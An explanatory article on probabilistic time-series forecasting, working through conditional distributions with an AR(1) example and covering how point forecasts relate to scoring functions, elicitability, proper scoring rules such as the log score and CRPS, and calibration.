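# Forecasting the Conditional Distribution of a Time Series: How It Differs from Point Forecasting, and What Parametric Assumptions Buy

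## Time series, histories and conditional distributions

A time series is a sequence of measurements in order of time, such as a country's monthly unemployment rate, the daily closing price of a share or the temperature of a furnace minute by minute. Forecasting a series means using its values so far to predict later ones. A point forecast is a single number for a future value, such as 23 degrees for tomorrow's high. A probabilistic forecast is a full probability distribution for that value, which gives the chance that the outcome will fall in any given range. *Beyond Point Forecasts* (Besher, Pathak and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes probabilistic forecasting as estimating the distribution of a future value given the observed past, and treats point forecasts and intervals as summaries of that distribution. The full distribution matters most when the main concern is an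 unusual outcome. For example, a health authority planning hospital beds needs to know how high case numbers might go, and a bank's risk managers need to know the chance of a rare large loss.

### Random variables and their realisations

Statisticians model a time series as the output of a random process, a family of random variables X(1), X(2), X(3) and so on, one for each moment. A random variable can take various values with various probabilities, and its realisation is the value that actually occurs. By convention, a capital X stands for the random variable and a small x for the realisation. The textbook page *The statistical forecasting perspective* gives the example of next month's sales, which are a random quantity until somebody adds them up at the end of the month, and the total is then the realisation.

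A whole sequence has a realisation too. In LibreTexts' *Introduction and Examples*, Alexander Aue defines a time series as a realisation of a random process, and he warns that people often use the same term for the process itself. The two are easy to confuse because an analyst typically gets only one realisation. In Aue's example, the yearly sunspot counts from 1700 to 1994, all 295 numbers form one realisation of the sunspot process, and we can't observe a second one for the same years. The lecture notes *Stationarity* give two more examples of single realisations, a share price since January and a cardiogram of the past hundred seconds.

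The history is the part of the realisation that the forecaster has observed, namely the values x(1), …, x(t), where t is the time of the forecast. To the forecaster, the values after t are still random variables.

### The running example

An artificial series, small enough to work by hand, will carry most of the definitions. Each value follows from the one before it by the rule

X(t) = 0.8 X(t−1) + Z(t).

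Here Z(t) is a random shock with a standard normal distribution, the bell-shaped curve with mean 0 and variance 1. (Variance is the average squared distance from the mean; its square root, the standard deviation, measures spread in the units of the series.) The shocks are independent, so knowing the earlier ones doesn't help predict the next. Each new value keeps 80 per cent of the old one and adds fresh noise. Textbooks call this an autoregressive process of order one, or AR(1), because the series depends on its own previous value. QuantEcon's lecture *AR(1) Processes* lists labour income, dividends and productivity among the series that economists represent this way.

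Suppose the latest value is 2. The rule uses only the most recent value, so earlier ones do not matter. The next value then has a normal distribution with mean 1.6 and variance 1. A probabilistic forecaster would like to be able to state the full distribution of the next value of a real series in the same way.

### The conditional distribution

The conditional distribution of a future value is the set of probabilities for all its possible values, given the history. The usual way to write it down is as a function. For a horizon of h steps ahead and any number x,

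F(x | history) = P( X(t+h) ≤ x, given X(1) = x(1), …, X(t) = x(t) ).

The vertical bar means "given". The formula has two inputs, a threshold x that the user can set to any number and the history that occurred. A different history would generally produce a different function of x.

F is a cumulative distribution function, which gives the probability that the future value is at or below each threshold. It rises from 0 to 1 as the threshold increases. In the running example, with latest value 2 and horizon one, F(0 | history) is about 0.05, so there is roughly a 5 per cent chance that the next value is zero or lower. F(2 | history) is about 0.66, so there is roughly a 34 per cent chance that the next value is above 2.

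The same distribution can also be described by its density, a curve. The area under the curve between two points is the probability of an outcome between them, and F(x) is the whole area to the left of x. In the running example, the density of the next value is a bell curve centred on 1.6. The area under it between 1 and 2 is 0.38, which matches F(2) − F(1) = 0.66 − 0.27 up to rounding. The height of a density is not a probability. The curve is about 0.4 high at 1.6, but the probability that the next value equals exactly 1.6 is zero. The probability that it falls within an interval of width 0.1 centred on 1.6 is about 0.04.

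All the common summaries come off a single picture, the graph of F with thresholds along the bottom and probabilities up the side.

- **Median.** Go up the side to 0.5, across to the curve and down to the axis. The number there is the median, the value that the outcome is equally likely to exceed or fall short of. In the example it is 1.6.
- **Quantiles.** The same movement from any other height gives a quantile. Starting at 0.9 leads to the 90 per cent quantile, 2.88, which the next value has a one-in-ten chance of exceeding. Starting at 0.1 leads to 0.32.
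- **Intervals.** Two quantiles make an interval. The stretch from 0.32 to 2.88 leaves a tenth of the probability on each side, so it is an 80 per cent interval. For 95 per cent the heights are 0.025 and 0.975, and the interval runs from −0.36 to 3.56.
- **Mean.** The mean has no fixed height on the side of the graph. It is the threshold at which the area under the curve to its left equals the area between the curve and the ceiling of 1 to its right. A normal curve is symmetric, so here the mean is also 1.6.

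If the distribution is normal, the intervals can be calculated without the graph. The table of multipliers in *Prediction intervals* gives 1.28 standard deviations on either side of the mean for 80 per cent and 1.96 for 95 per cent. The standard deviation in the example is 1, so the intervals are 1.6 ± 1.28 and 1.6 ± 1.96. Unlike the graph, which works for a distribution of any shape, these multipliers work only for a normal one.

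A forecast over several steps has one such distribution for each future moment, but these separate distributions are not enough to answer questions about the whole path. *Foundation Model Forecasts* (Perez-Diaz, Loach and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a risk manager who wants the probability that losses over five days add up to more than 5 per cent. Knowing the distribution of each day's return is not enough, because losses might cluster on consecutive days or cancel out. The risk manager needs the joint distribution, which gives the probabilities of all combinations of future values. Forecasting only the next value is the simplest case, and it already raises most of the difficulties of principle.

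### Conditional and marginal distributions

Someone who knows the rule of the running example but has seen none of its values can still say that X(t) is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 2.78. This is the marginal distribution, the distribution of a value when no other values of the series are known. Over a long stretch of time, the series takes values that follow this distribution. It is also called the unconditional or long-run distribution, and weather forecasters call it climatology.

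Tamayo, in *The AR(1) Process*, compares the unconditional and conditional distributions of the general AR(1) process. Knowing the previous value shifts the mean and reduces the standard deviation. In the running example, the mean moves from 0 to 1.6 and the standard deviation falls from 1.67 to 1.

| Threshold x | Probability that the next value is at most x, given that the latest is 2 | Long-run probability of a value of at most x |
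|---|---|---|
| −2 | below 0.001 | 0.12 |
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.92 | 0.96 |

This series is at −2 or below about an eighth of the time, but it almost never falls that low immediately after a 2. The conditional distribution also shifts with the latest value. After a −1, it would be a bell curve centred on −0.8, while the marginal distribution would be unchanged.

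The marginal distribution is a valid forecast. Its 95 per cent interval runs from −3.27 to 3.27, and over a long record 95 per cent of the values fall inside it. Graziani, Rosner and colleagues (2019) make the same point about weather in *Probabilistic Recalibration of Forecasts*. A forecaster who uses only long-term averages can state probabilities that match the observed frequencies as well as those from a perfect model of today's atmosphere. The forecasts from averages are vaguer only because they use less information. In the running example, ignoring the latest value widens the interval from 3.9 to 6.5 units.

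Knowing today's value helps less as the forecast horizon grows. Tamayo describes the long-run distribution as the one that remains when the last known value is very far in the past. A forecast of the running example a hundred steps ahead is, for practical purposes, the marginal distribution, whatever today's value is.

### Stationary, ergodic and other terms

A process is **stationary** if its probability laws do not change when time is shifted. The textbook chapter *Stochastic Processes* gives the example that the values at times 1, 5 and 7 have the same joint distribution as the values at times 12, 16 and 18, which are eleven steps later. The running example is stationary if it has been going for a long time. If the 0.8 is replaced by 1, the process becomes a random walk, in which each value is the previous one plus a shock. A random walk is not stationary because its variance grows by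 1 with every step, so its distribution is far wider at step 100 than at step 10.

The running example is stationary, but its values change over time, and its conditional distribution changes with them. The rule that gives the conditional distribution from past values stays the same. Whenever the latest value is 2, the next value is normal with mean 1.6 and variance 1, regardless of the date. Graziani and colleagues build this into their notation for forecasts, where the same information always leads to the same distribution.

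**Autocovariance.** The covariance of two quantities measures how far they tend to be above or below their means together. The autocovariance at lag j is the covariance between two values of a stationary series j steps apart. In the running example it is 2.78 at lag 0, where it equals the variance, 2.22 at lag 1 and 1.78 at lag 2. It falls by a fifth with each lag, reaching 0.30 at lag 10. A series of independent draws has zero autocovariance at every lag except 0. Some authors call a process stationary when only its mean, variance and autocovariances stay the same over time, which is a weaker condition than the one above. The two conditions are equivalent when the values are jointly normal, because the means and covariances then determine the whole distribution.

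A process is **ergodic**, in the sense that matters for forecasting, if averages over one long record converge to the expected values of the process. QuantEcon cautions that authors use the word in different ways. The running example is ergodic, so the average of enough consecutive values will be close to 0. *Stochastic Processes* also gives an example of a stationary process that is not ergodic. Draw a number C once from a standard normal distribution, and let every value of the series be C plus fresh independent noise. Each value has mean 0 across all the series that might have arisen. But if C came out as 1.3, the average of this particular series converges to 1.3, and more data from the same record will never reveal that the expected value was 0.

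The **innovation** is the part of a new value that the history could not predict. If the latest value of the running example is 2 and the next is 2.3, the history accounted for 1.6 and the innovation is 0.7. In this series the innovation is just the shock Z(t). It contributes 1 of the long-run variance of 2.78, and the other 1.78 is variation that can be predicted from the history. Tong and Wang (2025), in *AI Foundation Model for Time Series with Innovations Representation*, use the word more strictly, for a sequence of independent random numbers from which one could rebuild the original series exactly. For a stationary Gaussian process, meaning one whose values are jointly normal, the ordinary prediction errors form such a sequence. For other processes one may not exist, as Murray Rosenblatt showed with counterexamples.

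A **parametric model** is a family of distributions in which a finite set of numbers, the parameters, identifies each member. Tamayo's general AR(1) process has three parameters: the long-run mean, the fraction of the previous value's deviation from that mean that carries over, and the standard deviation of the shocks. Setting them to 0, 0.8 and 1 gives the running example. Anyone who accepts the family and knows the three parameters can write down the conditional distribution for every possible history, including histories that have never occurred. "Parametric" also has a narrower meaning in forecasting software. Perez-Diaz and colleagues call a forecast parametric when a program outputs the parameters of a chosen distribution for each future step, such as the mean and variance of a normal distribution. The program may calculate them by any method, and the process behind the data need not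 belong to a simple family.

In the running example, the rule is given in advance, so only the shocks are uncertain. A forecaster with a real series has the history but not the rule. The next value will be observed only once, so the forecaster will never see the other values that could have occurred. How can anyone learn the distribution that value came from? And since the mean is a feature of the same unseen distribution, is it any easier to learn?

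## What a point forecast targets and what it leaves out

If the last value of the running example is 2, the natural best guess for the next is 1.6. The forecast distribution is symmetric, and 1.6 is its mean, median and mode (the point where the density is highest), so the guess is the same whichever of the three we mean by "best".

Many real quantities have lopsided distributions. Sales, for example, can't fall below zero but are occasionally very large. *Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?* (2022), a commentary on retail forecasting, works through an example with this shape, a gamma distribution with density y·exp(−y) for positive y, which peaks at 1 and has a long right tail. The best forecast is 2 if the penalty is the squared error, 1.678 if it is the absolute error, and 0.693 if it is the absolute error as a percentage of the outcome.

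| Forecast issued | Expected squared error | Expected absolute error | Expected percentage error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (the mean) | 2.00 | 1.08 | 127% |
| 1.678 (the median) | 2.10 | 1.05 | 105% |
| 0.693 | 3.71 | 1.39 | 69% |

Each forecast has the lowest penalty in one column. The three columns use different penalties but the same forecaster's beliefs about the outcome. A request for a best guess is therefore incomplete until somebody specifies either the penalty or the feature of the distribution they want, such as the mean or a quantile. Such a feature is called a functional.

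### Which number minimises which penalty

A scoring function S(x, y) is the penalty for forecasting x when the outcome is y. The forecaster does not know y in advance, so chooses the x with the lowest expected penalty under the conditional distribution. Below, Y is the future value, μ its conditional mean and F its conditional distribution function.

**Squared error.** Write Y − x as (Y − μ) + (μ − x), square it and take the expected value. The cross term vanishes because Y − μ is zero on average, which leaves

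E[(Y − x)²] = E[(Y − μ)²] + (μ − x)².

The first term is the variance of the outcome, which the forecaster can't change. The second is zero only when x = μ, so the conditional mean minimises the expected squared error. In the running example, the expected squared error is 1 for a forecast of 1.6 and 1.16 for a forecast of 2.

**Absolute error.** Raise the forecast from x by a tiny amount d. If the outcome is below x, which has probability F(x), the error grows by d. If it is above, which has probability 1 − F(x), the error shrinks by d. The expected change is

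d × [F(x) − (1 − F(x))] = d × [2F(x) − 1].

Raising the forecast x lowers the expected absolute error while F(x) is below 0.5 and increases it once F(x) is above 0.5. The expected error is smallest at the conditional median, where F(x) = 0.5.

**Pinball loss.** This penalty is also proportional to the size of the miss, but it has different rates for the two directions. For a chosen level α between 0 and 1, it equals α(y − x) if the outcome is above the forecast and (1 − α)(x − y) if it is below. With α = 0.9, a forecast that is too low by one unit costs 0.9, and one that is too high by one unit costs 0.1. The same tiny step now changes the expected penalty by

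d × [(1 − α)F(x) − α(1 − F(x))] = d × [F(x) − α].

The expected loss is smallest at the α-quantile, where F(x) = α. In the running example, the 0.9-quantile is 2.88. When α = 0.5, the loss is half the absolute error, so the minimizer is again the median.

Percentage error divides the absolute error by the outcome, which gives extra weight to small outcomes. Scoring by it is equivalent to scoring by absolute error under a new density proportional to f(y)/y, where f is the original density. The best forecast is therefore the median of this reweighted distribution. In the gamma example, the new density is exp(−y), and its median is ln 2, or about 0.693.

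These results hold separately for each history. A program that can issue a different forecast for every history will therefore get the lowest average squared error over a long record by forecasting the conditional mean each time. Under the pinball loss, the best forecast is instead a conditional quantile, and estimating it by minimizing that loss is called quantile regression.

### Gneiting's simulation

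Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, showed that an evaluation can go badly wrong when the penalty and the forecast do not match. He simulated a volatile daily asset value, where each day's value is the square of a normal variable Z with mean 0. The variance of Z is 0.05, plus 0.75 times the previous day's variance, plus 0.20 times the previous day's asset value, so calm and turbulent days come in clusters.

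Three forecasters predict the next day's value. The statistician knows the rule and the current variance, and forecasts the true conditional mean, which equals that variance. The optimist forecasts 5 every day, and the pessimist 0.05. Gneiting scored 100,000 consecutive forecasts from each with four penalties. The relative error in the last column is the absolute error divided by the forecast, while the percentage error divides it by the outcome.

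| Forecaster | Squared error | Absolute error | Percentage error (as a multiple) | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 | 258,000 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 1,396,000 | 0.87 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 | 14,000 | 19.24 |
| "Mr. Bayes" | 5.07 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

Of the first three forecasters, the statistician does best only on squared error. The pessimist, who ignores the data, has the lowest absolute and percentage errors, and the optimist has the lowest relative error.

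The square of a standard normal variable has mean 1, but its median is only 0.455, because most draws are close to zero and squaring makes them smaller still. On a day when the variance is 1, the statistician's forecast is 0.55 above the median and the pessimist's is 0.41 below it. The median is the forecast that minimises expected absolute error, and the two forecasts are about equally far from it, so their absolute errors are nearly the same on average.

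Percentage error fails for a different reason. Some simulated outcomes are so close to zero that dividing by them turns an ordinary miss into a huge percentage. The expected percentage error is infinite for every positive forecast here, so the averages in that column depend on a few of the smallest outcomes, and forecasts close to zero score best.

Gneiting then told the statistician the penalty in advance and renamed this forecaster Mr. Bayes. Mr. Bayes has the same knowledge but issues a different number for each penalty: the variance itself for squared error, 0.455 times the variance for absolute error, 2.366 times the variance for relative error, and 0.0000000001 for percentage error. He has the lowest score for every penalty, tied with the statistician on squared error, even though his percentage-error forecast is useless to anyone who wants to know the asset's value.

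The constant forecasters are exaggerated examples, but evaluators often use these penalties. Gneiting collected three surveys of businesses and organisations from 1995 to 2007, in which 44 to 52 per cent of respondents used percentage error. In the published version of the paper, Gneiting warned that this penalty leads to severe underforecasting and advised businesses to reconsider it.

Percentage error is still in use. *Foundation or Formula?* (2026) compared TimesFM-3, Google's pretrained forecasting model, with classical methods on simulated series. On one type of series, the seasonal naive method, which repeats the value from the same point in the last season, ranked first by percentage error. On the same forecasts, AutoARIMA, an automated classical method, ranked first by a scaled version of absolute error once the series had at least 48 values. On another type, every series contained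 a zero, so percentage error was undefined.

*QuitoBench* (2026) ranked forecasting models by both squared and absolute error across 232,200 test cases. The same model came first overall under both measures, and the two rankings had an average correlation of 0.85 across 18 set-ups. In individual cases, though, the best model by absolute error was also the best by squared error only 54.4 per cent of the time. The choice of error measure therefore matters more when picking a model for one series than when ranking models over thousands.

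### Consistent scoring functions and elicitability

The derivations above start from a penalty and find the best number. An evaluator usually has the opposite problem. The evaluator wants a particular functional, say the mean, and needs a penalty that a forecaster can't improve by reporting something else. Gneiting calls a scoring function **consistent** for a functional T if, for every distribution F in the class under study and every number x,

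E[S(T(F), Y)] ≤ E[S(x, Y)], where Y has distribution F.

A scoring function is consistent for a functional T if forecasting T(F) minimizes the expected score when the outcome has distribution F, and **strictly consistent** if no other forecast attains that minimum. Squared error is strictly consistent for the mean among distributions with finite variance, and absolute error is consistent for the median.

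Squared error is not the only choice for the mean. Take any convex function φ, meaning one whose graph never dips below its tangent lines, and define

S(x, y) = φ(y) − φ(x) − φ′(x)(y − x).

If the forecaster issues x instead of the mean μ, the expected penalty rises by φ(μ) − φ(x) − φ′(x)(μ − x). This is the gap at μ between the curve and its tangent line at x, and it is never negative. So every penalty of this form is consistent for the mean, and φ(x) = x² gives squared error. Leonard Savage showed in 1971 that, under mild smoothness conditions, no other penalties are. Quantiles have a similar family, formed by applying the pinball loss after an increasing transformation of both the forecast and the outcome.

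A functional is **elicitable** if at least one scoring function is strictly consistent for it. The mean and the quantiles are. Conditional value-at-risk, a popular measure of financial risk, is not. It is the average loss in the worst share of cases, for instance the worst tenth, and it also goes by the name expected shortfall. (Value-at-risk is the quantile where that worst share begins.)

A small example shows why. Suppose position A will lose 2 for certain, while position B will lose 4 with probability 5 per cent and otherwise nothing. The average loss in the worst tenth of cases is 2 for both. If a coin toss decides which position an investor holds, the chance of losing 4 is 2.5 per cent and the chance of losing 2 is 50 per cent. The worst tenth then consists of 2.5 percentage points at 4 and 7.5 at 2, which average 2.5. But if a scoring function made 2 the best forecast for both A and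 B, 2 would also be the best forecast for the mixture, because the mixture's expected penalty is the average of the other two. So no scoring function can make the average loss in the worst tenth of cases the best forecast for all three. Kent Osband showed that, in general, if two distributions share a value of an elicitable functional, any mixture of them shares it too.

Adding the quantile repairs the problem. Fissler and Ziegel (2015), in *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle*, proved that value-at-risk and expected shortfall are elicitable as a pair, under mild conditions. Fissler, Ziegel and Gneiting (2015), in *Expected Shortfall is jointly elicitable with Value at Risk*, gave scoring functions that banks can use. Let r be the return, v the forecast of its α-quantile and s the forecast of the average return below that quantile. One version is

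S = (I − α)(v − r) + exp(s) × [I(v − r)/α + s − v − 1],

where I is 1 if r ≤ v and 0 otherwise. The first part is the pinball loss for v. In the second part, if v is the true quantile, the expected value of the bracket is s minus the true shortfall minus 1. Multiplied by exp(s), this is lowest when s equals the true shortfall. A wrong v can only make the bracket larger on average. The forecast of the shortfall is thus scored against a quantile that the same forecaster has to get right.

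Elicitability matters more for ranking forecasters than for checking a single one. A regulator can test whether a bank's risk figures are correct without a consistent scoring function. But in a simulation by Fissler and colleagues, such tests accepted a bank model that used only the long-run distribution of returns, while the regulator's standard model also used the current mean. A comparison by joint score is sensitive to that extra information.

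### Forecasts with an unstated target

Many published forecasts specify neither a penalty for errors nor the functional being forecast. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York asks people what they believe their annual earnings will be in four months, without saying whether to give a mean, a median or a mode. Dimitriadis, Patton and Schmidt (2019), in *Testing Forecast Rationality for Measures of Central Tendency*, analysed nearly 4,000 answers. They could reject the hypothesis that respondents were giving their mean or their median, but not that they were giving the mode, the single most likely outcome. The Federal Reserve staff's forecasts of economic growth showed the opposite pattern and fitted the mean. An evaluator who used squared error on both would be treating the households' answers as means, which they apparently were not.

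The test can rule out a functional but cannot confirm one, and the answers of younger respondents with below-median incomes did not fit any measure. The mode is also hard to evaluate because no scoring function is strictly consistent for it across distributions with a single highest peak. A penalty of 1 for any miss larger than some distance c comes close, but the best forecast under it is the midpoint of the most probable interval of width 2c, which may not be the mode.

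Schmidt, Katzfuss and Gneiting (2015), in *Interpretation of point forecasts with unknown directive*, argue that past forecasts and outcomes can identify at most the functional, not the penalty behind it, because many penalties lead to the same functional. They also let the functional vary with circumstances. Under that interpretation, the Federal Reserve's growth forecasts and a European weather centre's rainfall forecasts for London both tended to exaggerate when extreme values were expected. Describing the growth forecasts as plain means may therefore be too simple.

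### What one number leaves out

A point forecast can be of little use even when it equals its target exactly. Suppose a court ruling tomorrow will move a share price up by 1 or down by 1, with equal chance. The best forecast under squared error is the mean change, 0, which cannot happen. The median doesn't help, because every number from −1 to 1 is a median and has the same expected absolute error. Adding the variance still doesn't determine the distribution. A normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 has the same mean and variance as the court case, but it gives a 38 per cent chance of a change smaller than half a unit in either direction, which is impossible in the court case.

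A point forecast can also leave out what a decision needs when the costs of error are unequal. Suppose a shop has to choose its stock before it knows demand, and each unit of unmet demand costs p while each unsold unit costs h. Rossi, Prestwich and colleagues (2012) give the standard result in *Confidence-based Optimization for the Newsvendor Problem*: the stock that minimizes expected cost is the quantile of demand at level p/(p + h). This follows from the derivation above, because the shop's cost is the pinball loss at that level multiplied by p + h.

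Suppose a shortage costs nine times as much per unit as a surplus. The stock that minimizes expected cost is then the 9/(9 + 1) = 0.9 quantile of demand. If demand, measured in thousands of units above a fixed baseline, is normal with mean 1.6 and standard deviation 1, the best stock is 2.88. If the standard deviation is 2, the best stock is 4.16. The mean forecast is 1.6 in both cases, so it isn't enough to determine how much to stock. With a standard deviation of 1 and a surplus cost of 1 per thousand units, the expected cost is 3.99 if the shop stocks the mean and 1.75 if it stocks the 0.9 quantile.

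Transforming a forecast of the mean can also give the wrong answer, because the mean of a nonlinear function is generally not the function evaluated at the mean. In the running example, the next value has mean 1.6, and 1.6 squared is 2.56, but the mean of the squared value is 2.56 plus the variance, or 3.56. Gneiting's simulation is an extreme case. The mean of Z is 0 every day, so squaring a perfect forecast of the mean gives 0 for an asset whose average value is 1. Practitioners meet this problem most often with logarithms, because they like to model the logarithm of sales or prices. If the logarithm is normal with mean 1.6 and variance 1, the mean of the original quantity is 8.17. Exponentiating the mean of the logarithm gives 4.95, which is the median of the original quantity, because applying an increasing function to a quantile gives the corresponding quantile of the transformed variable.

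The mean of a sum is the sum of the means, but medians generally do not add up this way. In the retail commentary, sales of two products each follow the gamma distribution from the start of this discussion, with median 1.678. The medians add up to 3.356, but the median of total sales is 3.672 if the two are independent, 3.420 if they are strongly positively correlated and 3.828 if they are negatively correlated. The mean of the total is 4 in every case.

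### When one number is enough

This additivity is an advantage of the mean. A retailer who forecasts sales by shop, by region and for the whole country needs the figures to agree, and forecasts of the mean can do so without any knowledge of how sales in different places move together. Gneiting thinks that forecasts should ideally be distributions, but also lists reasons why people still need single numbers: decisions, market mechanisms, reporting requirements, communication and tradition. For example, a stock order and a budget line are each a single number.

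For some costs, the mean is all a planner needs to make the decision. Suppose that a planner who chooses x pays c(x − Y)² for some positive constant c. By the identity for squared error, the expected cost is c(x − μ)² plus c times the variance. The choice of x does not affect the variance, so two planners whose forecasts have the same mean should make the same choice, even if their uncertainty is very different. They still need the variance to estimate how large the cost is likely to be. The mean is also enough when the payoff is linear in the outcome, as when a company earns a fixed margin on every unit sold and has no other decision to make.

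A point forecast therefore works well when the forecaster knows the user's loss function, or when the user has asked for a particular functional. Those conditions can be hard to meet in electricity markets. *EnergyBench* (Genov, Martinez Alonso and Bergmeir, 2026) describes a live benchmark in which models forecast the next day's prices, wind and solar output, and demand for every quarter-hour, half an hour before the European day-ahead auction closes. Each model returns one point forecast, plus nine quantiles if it can, and the benchmark measures both absolute and squared error. If the distribution of a price is skewed, no single number can be the best forecast under both measures. A trader whose costs grow with the square of the error would want the mean, and one who pays more for a shortfall than for a surplus would want a quantile. The Bank of England has partly addressed this problem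 by publishing the mean, median and mode of its forecasts for growth and inflation. A user for whom errors in one direction cost nine times as much as errors in the other can't find the right number among those three, but could read it off the full distribution.

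## Scoring a forecast distribution against a single outcome

If a forecaster predicts 23 degrees, the error is the difference between 23 and tomorrow's temperature. We can't compute the error of a forecast distribution this way, because we observe only one outcome and never the true conditional distribution. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, model each date's outcome as a single draw from that date's true distribution, with the evaluator seeing only the forecast and the outcome.

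An evaluator can still assess the forecasts by penalising each one with a rule that compares a distribution with a number, then averaging the penalties over many dates. The penalty on any one date equals its expected value given the history up to that date, plus a surprise. The surprises have mean zero given any history, so their average shrinks towards zero over a long record, provided that they aren't too variable. The average penalty therefore approaches the average of the expected penalties, even if no history ever occurs twice. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, describe the standard comparison, in which two forecasters cover the same dates and the one with the lower average penalty is ranked higher. They cite work that justifies this even when forecasts and outcomes are not stationary.

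### Proper scoring rules

The comparison is only useful if the true distribution has the lowest expected penalty. From here on, G is the true conditional distribution after some history and F is the forecast. A scoring rule S(F, y) gives the penalty for issuing F when the outcome is y. It is **proper** if, for every F and G,

E[S(G, Y)] ≤ E[S(F, Y)], where Y has distribution G,

and **strictly proper** if the two sides are equal only when F is G. Under a strictly proper rule, a forecaster who believes G can only expect to lose by issuing something else. Glenn Brier introduced the earliest example in 1950, for events that either happen or don't. The Brier score is (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise.

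A simple scoring rule can reward forecasters for understating uncertainty. One such rule scores a forecast by the height of its density at the outcome. In the running example with latest value 2, the true distribution is normal with mean 1.6 and variance 1, and its average score is 0.282. A normal forecast with the same mean and standard deviation 0.5 averages 0.357. Narrower forecasts with that mean score higher still, so a forecaster maximizing the average score would issue a spike at 1.6, which shows no uncertainty.

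Squared error, applied to the mean of the forecast distribution, is proper but not strictly proper, because forecasts with the same mean get the same penalty whatever their spread.

### The logarithmic score

Taking the logarithm of the density repairs the failed rule. The logarithmic score is

−log f(y),

where f is the density of the forecast. To see that it is proper, let g be the true density and use the fact that log u is never more than u − 1:

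E[log(f(Y)/g(Y))] ≤ E[f(Y)/g(Y)] − 1 ≤ 0.

The last step holds because averaging f/g under the density g gives the area under f wherever g is positive, which is at most 1. So no forecast has a lower expected score than g. The expected score of f exceeds that of g by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. Choosing parameters to minimise the average log score is maximum likelihood estimation, the usual way to fit a parametric model.

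The log score depends on the forecast only through its density at the outcome. In the running example, its expected value is 1.419 for the true distribution and 2.226 for the overconfident normal with standard deviation 0.5. Most of that gap comes from outcomes far from the centre. If the next value is 4.1, which is 2.5 true standard deviations above the mean, the true distribution scores 4.04 and the overconfident one 12.73. A forecast with zero density at the outcome has an infinite score, and one such date makes the average infinite no matter how many dates follow. Whether this is desirable depends on how bad it is for the user to have ruled out something that then happened.

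### The continuous ranked probability score

The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, extends Brier's idea to a numerical outcome. For any threshold x, the forecast gives a probability F(x) that the outcome will be at most x, and afterwards that event either happened or didn't. The CRPS adds up the Brier scores for all thresholds:

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx,

where 1{y ≤ x} is 1 if y ≤ x and 0 otherwise. On the graph of F, the indicator is a step that jumps from 0 to 1 at the outcome. The CRPS is the squared gap between the curve and the step, added up along the axis.

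To prove that it is proper, fix a threshold x and write I for the indicator 1{Y ≤ x}. I equals 1 with probability G(x), so its mean is G(x) and its variance is G(x)(1 − G(x)). Squared error splits into a variance and a squared distance from the mean, as it did for point forecasts:

E[(F(x) − I)²] = (F(x) − G(x))² + G(x)(1 − G(x)).

Integrating over all thresholds gives

E[CRPS(F, Y)] = ∫ (F(x) − G(x))² dx + ∫ G(x)(1 − G(x)) dx.

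The second integral does not depend on the forecast. It is the expected CRPS of G, and it is the minimum expected score because the first integral can't be negative. The first integral is zero only if F and G agree everywhere, so the CRPS is strictly proper for distributions with a finite mean.

Pic, Dombry and colleagues (2022) wrote the identity for conditional distributions in *Distributional regression and its evaluation with the CRPS*. Averaged over histories, the expected CRPS exceeds its minimum by the average of the first integral. They also derived how fast this excess can shrink as data accumulate. A forecaster can reach the minimum only by issuing the right distribution after almost every history. So a lower long-run average CRPS means that the forecasts are closer to the true distributions, in this squared sense, even though we never observe those distributions.

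A second formula is easier to compute:

CRPS(F, y) = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|,

where X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast. It charges for distance from the outcome and gives some credit for spread. In the running example, the expected values are:

- 1.128 − 0.564 = 0.564 for the true distribution;
- 0.892 − 0.282 = 0.610 for the overconfident normal with standard deviation 0.5;
- 0.798 − 0 = 0.798 for the median, 1.6, issued as a single number.

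A single-number forecast has no spread to offset its error, so its CRPS is its absolute error. Any normal distribution centred on 1.6 with a standard deviation below 2.83, nearly three times the true value, has a lower expected CRPS than the exact median used as a single-number forecast.

Some public rankings score point forecasts and distribution forecasts together. *LiveHouse-TS* (2026), a benchmark for pretrained forecasting models, does this with the CRPS, which is twice the pinball loss averaged over all quantile levels. It approximates that average with the nine levels from 0.1 to 0.9. A model that issues only a point forecast is scored as if it had forecast the same value at every level, so its CRPS is its mean absolute error. Such a model can therefore rank higher just by adding a rough spread to the same point forecasts.

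Forecasters in some fields prefer the CRPS to the log score. According to *Origins and Nature of Macroeconomic Instability in Vector Autoregressions* (2025), they do so because the CRPS rewards probability placed close to the outcome and is less sensitive to outliers. When the next value is 4.1, the CRPS is 1.94 for the true distribution and 2.22 for the overconfident one, a much smaller gap than between their log scores of 4.04 and 12.73.

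### Calibration, coverage and sharpness

An evaluator who sees an average CRPS of 0.610 cannot tell that 0.564 was possible, because the minimum depends on the unknown G. Scores rank forecasters against each other. To check one forecaster alone, an evaluator can test its **calibration**, which is how well its stated probabilities match what happens. The most familiar form of calibration is **coverage**, the share of outcomes that fall inside the forecast intervals, which should be about 80 per cent for 80 per cent intervals. Some forecasting methods come with guarantees on coverage, but anyone with a record of intervals and outcomes can measure it, even without a guarantee.

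The **probability integral transform**, or PIT, checks all levels at once. It is F(y), the forecast probability of a value no larger than the one that occurred. If the next value of the running example is 2.3, the PIT is 0.758 under the true distribution and 0.919 under the overconfident one. When the forecast distributions are true and continuous, PIT values are uniform between 0 and 1, so a histogram of many of them is flat. The outcome then falls below the forecast's 10 per cent quantile 10 per cent of the time, below its 20 per cent quantile 20 per cent of the time, and so on.

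The shape of a PIT histogram shows how a forecast is miscalibrated. With the overconfident forecast, 26 per cent of PIT values are below 0.1 and 26 per cent are above 0.9, instead of the expected 10 per cent each. The histogram is U-shaped, and the nominal 80 per cent intervals contain 48 per cent of outcomes. Forecasts that are too wide produce a hump in the middle.

**Sharpness** is how concentrated the forecast distributions are. It depends only on the forecasts, so one can measure it before any outcome arrives, for example by the average width of 80 per cent intervals. Gneiting and colleagues recommend that forecasters make their distributions as sharp as possible while keeping them calibrated.

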